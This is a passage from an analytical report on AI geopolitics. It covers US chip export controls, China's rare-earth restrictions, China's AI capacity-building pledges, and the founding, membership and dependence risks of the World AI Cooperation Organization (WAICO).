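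Ma's argument is stronger when applied to the free models that Chinese companies publish. A health ministry needs no American licence to use such a model, but if controls slow the Chinese developers, the ministry gets a worse model. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. DeepSeek trained the model behind its breakthrough on about 2,000 H800s, a chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with the 2022 limits and that the bureau banned a year later.

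So far, though, the controls have not cut off the supply, since China still produced notable models in 2025. Some people think the chip shortage pushed Chinese companies to be more efficient, which would mean poor users gained something from the controls, but nobody can check what would have happened without them. The November rule is a harder test because it targets the rented computing power that Chinese developers have relied on, and it has been in force for only a few weeks. If it works as Washington intends, users of Chinese models in Africa and Asia will probably be worse off, unless American and European companies publish free models that are just as good.

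### China's own controls

China restricts exports too, and it has a stronger position in minerals than in chips. Sullivan said in 2023 that China processed more than 80% of critical minerals. That year it began to require export licences for gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips, and in December 2024 it banned their sale to the United States. In April 2025, two days after Trump announced sweeping tariffs, it began to require export licences for seven rare earths, a family of metals used in the magnets of motors, missiles and disk drives.

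The April rule applied to buyers everywhere. Indian manufacturers had nothing to do with the American tariffs, but Bajaj Auto and other makers of electric scooters cut production that summer because they could not get enough Chinese magnets. The rule meets one of Ma's standards, since it did not single out a country, but fails another because it interrupted supply chains. It also hurt companies in the Global South in the course of a dispute with Washington.

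On October 9, 2025, fifteen days after Ma's speech to the Security Council, China's commerce ministry went much further, announcing that foreign companies would need a Chinese licence to export goods from their own countries if Chinese rare earths made up 0.1% or more of the goods' value. The ministry would decide case by case on rare earths for advanced chips and for AI research with possible military uses. The United States has long claimed the same kind of authority over foreign goods made with its technology, and Beijing has long objected.

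The ministry argued that rare earths have military uses and that controlling them is a normal, lawful way to protect national security and prevent the spread of weapons. It said that a licence is not a ban and that civilian buyers who followed the rules would get their goods. It also pointed out that the United States controls far more products and had widened its blacklist of companies ten days earlier. The ministry has some grounds for blaming the United States for the escalation, but its defence of the measures is nearly the same as the one in Sullivan's 2023 speech, which also cited tailored restrictions and legitimate security concerns.

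China's conduct doesn't show that Ma is wrong about American controls. If overstretching national security harms developing countries, it harms them whichever government does it. But China's conduct makes it hard to read his speech as stating a principle that China accepts for itself. A consistent principle would let governments restrict goods for security reasons, but require them to show that the danger is real, make the restriction no broader than the danger requires, and spare third countries where they can. The Huawei warning and the rare earth rule of October 2025 would both have trouble meeting that standard.

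After talks in Kuala Lumpur and a meeting between Trump and Xi, China suspended the October rule for a year and the United States suspended the wider blacklist. The April 2025 licences stayed in place. Vice-Premier He Lifeng met Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Trade Representative Jamieson Greer in New York on September 20, 2026, with an extension of the Kuala Lumpur arrangement on the agenda. They also discussed AI, as China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reports. This was the first AI dialogue within the two countries' trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Officials had met about AI once before, in Geneva in May 2024, to discuss its risks.

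The commerce ministry promised to stay in close contact but gave no details of what the two sides said about AI. Including AI in trade talks makes it easier to exchange chips for minerals, which could help third countries if both governments relaxed their rules, but it also excludes those countries from the discussion. The November rule followed eight weeks later. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) attributes the drafting to the National Security Council and the Treasury, which Bessent runs.

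## What has China done for developing countries, and how have they responded?

China has mostly offered developing countries training, free models and new institutions. Its first big success came on July 1, 2024, when the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 78/311 on AI capacity building. Capacity building covers the training, funding, equipment and joint research that help a country use and develop AI itself. China drafted the text, more than 140 countries co-sponsored it, and the Assembly passed it without a vote, with American support. In it, governments agreed that developing countries needed help to catch up.

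Resolution 78/311 provided no funding and does not bind the states that backed it. Cai and Guan (2026), in *The Differentiated Global South*, a report from Fudan University in Shanghai, note that the Assembly had already linked AI governance to the digital divide and capacity building in March 2024. The United States drafted that earlier resolution. So 78/311 is good evidence that nearly every government could accept China's wording, but it doesn't show which governments were enthusiastic about it or which countries benefited.

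### Training: promises and headcounts

In September 2024 Foreign Minister Wang Yi presented the AI Capacity-Building Action Plan for Good and for All in New York. China promised ten workshops and seminars, mainly for developing countries, by the end of 2025. That December, China and Zambia founded the Group of Friends for International Cooperation on AI Capacity Building, in which UN member states meet to discuss the subject. By May 2026 the group had held four open meetings and three workshops in China, with nearly 200 representatives taking part, according to its Chinese co-chair, Fu Cong. Minlu Zhang (2026) reports his figures in *China calls for stronger cooperation over AI*, an article for the state-run China Daily. Fu also announced regional workshops in Africa and the Asia-Pacific, which the group would run with a UN department.

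Most of the governments at the Tsinghua workshop in May 2025 sent one person, who could brief a ministry afterwards but could hardly start a national programme alone. It is unclear how the participants used the training, or whether China held all ten of the events it had promised to hold by the end of 2025. The group held three workshops, but Chinese ministries and universities also run courses that may count towards the ten.

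In September 2025 China promised 200 training programmes on AI and the digital economy. Fu's figures cover only the Group of Friends, so they can't show how many of these programmes have taken place. Ten months later Xi promised developing countries 5,000 training places over five years, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026), which summarises the Chinese business magazine Caixin. The two promises may overlap, since 200 programmes would provide 5,000 places if each took 25 people, but this is only a guess from the arithmetic.

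A thousand places a year would be about ten times what the Group of Friends has provided. But spread over some 130 developing countries, that is about eight people per country each year. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs counts seminars as well as training, so a place could mean a week's visit.

Xi also promised to set up AI cooperation centres with regional bodies such as the African Union, and to deploy Mazu, a Chinese AI system for early weather warnings, in 30 countries. The promise about Mazu will be the easiest of these to check, because it will be clear after a storm whether people were warned in time.

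Some joint projects go further than seminars. *South-South cooperation* (Tao, 2025), an analysis for the consultancy Sinolytics, mentions a laboratory run by China and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) that helped Malaysia create a language model compliant with Islamic law. Another laboratory, shared with Brazil, works on AI for farm machinery. These projects come closer to Ma's promise of joint research because people in the partner country help to build something. Tao does not measure their results.

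### How WAICO went from a proposal to a treaty

When Ma explained the proposal for the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai in July 2025, he set out three aims for it:

- Business and innovation: WAICO should be "a platform connecting supply with demand" and remove barriers between countries.
- The AI divide: it should help to carry out resolution 78/311 and the Action Plan.
- Rules: it should coordinate national strategies, regulations and technical standards, and gradually produce a framework that most countries accept.

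At that point China was only considering Shanghai as the headquarters and was inviting other governments to discuss the arrangements. Almost a year later, the plan still had little detail. Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026) compared 15 international AI bodies and agreements in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, a draft written mostly at Tsinghua. They gave one point each for a charter, a secretariat, a budget, voting rules and a defined membership. WAICO scored one out of five, the joint lowest.

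A month after that draft, on July 16, 2026, representatives of 29 countries signed WAICO's founding agreement. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation with its headquarters in Shanghai. Eight more countries signed on July 30 and 31, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). China's legislature ratified the agreement on November 6, according to *Roundup* (2026) by the state news agency Xinhua. Three days later, the Chinese business outlet Yicai reported, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that China was the first of 38 founding members to ratify it and would work to get the organisation running. WAICO was therefore not yet operating in November 2026.

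The agreement fills several of the gaps that Guey and colleagues found. A Council will make decisions and a Secretariat will carry them out, according to *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, by SESEC, a European project that follows standard-setting in China. The Council can also admit observers and set up working groups. The state broadcaster CCTV adds that the agreement covers decision-making procedures and membership. Neither summary mentions a budget or what members must pay, so the most important of the five points is still open. If China pays for nearly everything, it will probably have most of the influence, whatever the voting rules.

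WAICO's powers look weak, and China seems to want it that way. CCTV assured prospective members that joining would not put unnecessary limits on their AI development or affect their cooperation with anyone else. That makes WAICO easy to join, but it also means WAICO could hardly stop a member from building a dangerous system. It also cannot make the US government grant an export licence. It might still spread technical standards by making them convenient to adopt.

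### Who has signed, and who has not

SESEC lists 37 signatories, including China. The ministry's count of 38 means that one country missing from the list has probably signed since.

| Region | Signatories other than China | Some countries not on the list |
|---|---|---|
| South-East Asia | Brunei, Cambodia, Indonesia, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, Vietnam | Philippines, Singapore, Thailand |
| Central and South Asia | Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Pakistan, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan | Bangladesh, India |
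| Middle East | Iran, Oman | Saudi Arabia, United Arab Emirates |
| Africa | Algeria, Cameroon, Congo (Brazzaville), Ethiopia, Kenya, Lesotho, Mozambique, Senegal, South Africa, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo, Zambia | Egypt, Nigeria, Somalia |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | Brazil, Cuba, Dominica, Nicaragua, Venezuela | Argentina, Barbados, Mexico |
| Europe, with Russia and Georgia | Belarus, Georgia, Russia, Serbia | All members of the European Union |

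The United States and Japan are not on the list either. South-East Asia is well represented, but only 13 of Africa's 54 countries and no Pacific island states have signed.

Cai and Guan name India, Brazil, the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia as developing countries strong enough to pursue their own technology and rules. Of these, only Brazil has signed. They describe Pacific and Caribbean states as relying mainly on frameworks that others provide, and only Cuba and Dominica have signed from those regions. So WAICO has mostly attracted countries between these two groups. The others haven't necessarily rejected it. Eight governments signed two weeks after the ceremony, and some of those that haven't signed may be waiting to complete their own legal procedures or to see a published budget.

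SESEC also cites a Chinese estimate that the 37 countries have nearly half of the world's land and population. Their populations add up to about 40% of the world total, and China accounts for more than two-fifths of that 40%.

Governments also do not treat these bodies as exclusive. Brazil, Senegal and Serbia also belong to the Global Partnership on AI, whose members commit to human rights and democratic values. Saudi Arabia joined that partnership at a summit in India in February 2026, as Zawya reported. At the same summit, 86 countries, including China and the United States, endorsed a declaration that the benefits of AI must be shared fairly, according to The National (2026). That is more than twice as many as have signed up to WAICO, though endorsing a declaration commits a government to much less than joining an organisation. The demand for a fair share clearly has wide support, and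 governments can support it without endorsing China's way of meeting it.

### Partner or rival of the UN?

The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which the General Assembly created a month after China proposed WAICO, is a forum for discussing rules. WAICO could run courses and build data centres, which the Dialogue doesn't do, if it had the money, so Ma's claim that it would complement the UN is at least plausible. The UN could use the help. In the United Nations transcript of the September 2025 Security Council debate, Secretary-General António Guterres's proposals for financing capacity building in developing countries are all voluntary.

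WAICO and the Dialogue overlap because Ma wanted WAICO to produce a global framework for AI, and the Dialogue exists to discuss one. If WAICO's members agreed on a framework, it would reach the UN with the support of about 38 governments, and the United States and the European Union would have had no say in it. China Economic Review describes the new body as part of a push to shape technology governance "outside the United Nations system".

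Guterres seems less worried. He attended the signing and called WAICO a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 initiative, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). On formal ties with the UN, CCTV reported only that members would explore future cooperation.

Guey and colleagues tried to measure how the bodies' priorities differ. They rated how much each body's founding documents emphasise sovereignty, development and openness, then subtracted the emphasis on rights and safety. WAICO scored +2, the UN's Dialogue and scientific panel together scored 0, and the Council of Europe's AI convention scored −1.5. They conclude that WAICO would be the first standing organisation that is open to any state, sets no test of values for members, and puts development first.

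The scores depend on the authors' reading of short texts, and for WAICO they had only the proposal. SESEC's summary of the final agreement mentions safe, secure and ethical AI, so the gap may have narrowed a little. The authors also gave WAICO full marks for breadth of membership because any state may join, but only about a fifth of the world's states have joined so far.

### What developing countries say

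In the Security Council debate of September 2025, Pakistan praised China's resolution on capacity building, while Somalia warned of technological dependency. Pakistan later signed the WAICO agreement on the first day, and Somalia is not on SESEC's list. Pakistan sides with China on most things, so this contrast has limited significance.

Zambia chairs the Group of Friends with China, so it knows the programme well. Its ambassador to the UN, Chola Milambo, praised China warmly at Tsinghua in May 2025 and thanked it for help with weather warnings and farming. Zhao quotes him as saying that China's "humility and generosity" in sharing knowledge would stay with Zambians for a very long time. A year later, in New York, he sounded more like a negotiator. "Capacity building is not a transfer, it is a partnership," he said, and he asked for help that followed each country's own priorities. He also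 warned that gaps in computing power, data and finance could widen the divide, and a week of training does little to close those gaps.

Other guests were more positive. John Nusu Nwamanzi, a Kenyan official at the Tsinghua workshop, cited DeepSeek as a prime example of the growing influence of Chinese models. President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev of Kazakhstan said in Shanghai in July 2026 that WAICO could become a leading international institution.

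Nearly all of this praise comes from guests at events that China hosted or chaired, and it reached the public through Chinese state media, which have little reason to publish complaints. Signatures are better evidence than speeches because a government has to make a decision before it signs. Ratifications will be stronger evidence still, but by November only China had ratified.

### One dependence for another?

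Critics think China is mainly building a market. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China, writing in DigiChina's *Forum*, calls WAICO "a pathway for pushing the Global South onto China's AI stack", meaning its models and the chips, cloud services and software they run on. Tao describes developing countries as fast-growing markets that are more open to Chinese companies than Europe or the United States, and expects the partnerships to speed up exports of Huawei's chips and cloud services. SESEC compares WAICO with the Belt and Road Initiative, China's overseas infrastructure programme, and asks whether members will adopt Chinese-led standards.

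Ma's speech supports much of this. He wanted WAICO to match supply with demand, and in AI the supplier would usually be Chinese. He also wanted it to coordinate technical standards and to use China's "first mover advantage". Developing countries can still gain from a sale that benefits the seller. The United States also hopes to win customers when it offers complete packages of American AI.

Dependence usually develops without anyone forcing it. Suppose a health ministry sends its engineers on a free course that uses one company's cloud service. They come back knowing that service, so the ministry chooses it, stores its records there and builds its software around it. When the contract comes up for renewal, moving everything would cost more than accepting a higher price. Technical standards can make a whole country dependent in the same way if public buyers start requiring equipment that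 works with what they already own.

Open-weight models are the best reply to the critics, because the ministry can run a Chinese model on machines from any supplier and replace it when something better appears. If the training is good, it also leaves the country with people who can judge what they are buying. Even a government that prefers American products gains bargaining power from a second supplier. Johanna Costigan, also writing for DigiChina, thinks China's offers probably carry more weight in countries without leading AI laboratories, "which covers most of the world". Schaefer too finds this offer more attractive than China's earlier attempts to set up technology organisations, though she wants to see a broader range of countries sign before she believes in it.

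But the reply covers only the model. The ministry in the example got stuck on chips and cloud services, which are not free. The supply of new open models isn't guaranteed either. Schaefer notes that rising training costs tempt Chinese companies to keep their models closed, although Xi recommitted China to open source in July 2026. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, a German research institute, points to media reports that Beijing may restrict access to Chinese open models. If it did, countries would have only the versions they already had, and China would be withholding technology from developing countries, as Ma accuses others of doing.

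Cai and Guan, at a Chinese university, also warn that developing countries can slip back into dependence while they try to catch up. They recommend that cooperation agreements include clauses against lock-in, which might require a supplier to return a ministry's data in a form that a competitor can use. They write that getting developing countries onto a list of signatories "is not difficult", and would instead judge inclusion by whether a country can evaluate models, regulate what it buys, build its own datasets and get computing power.
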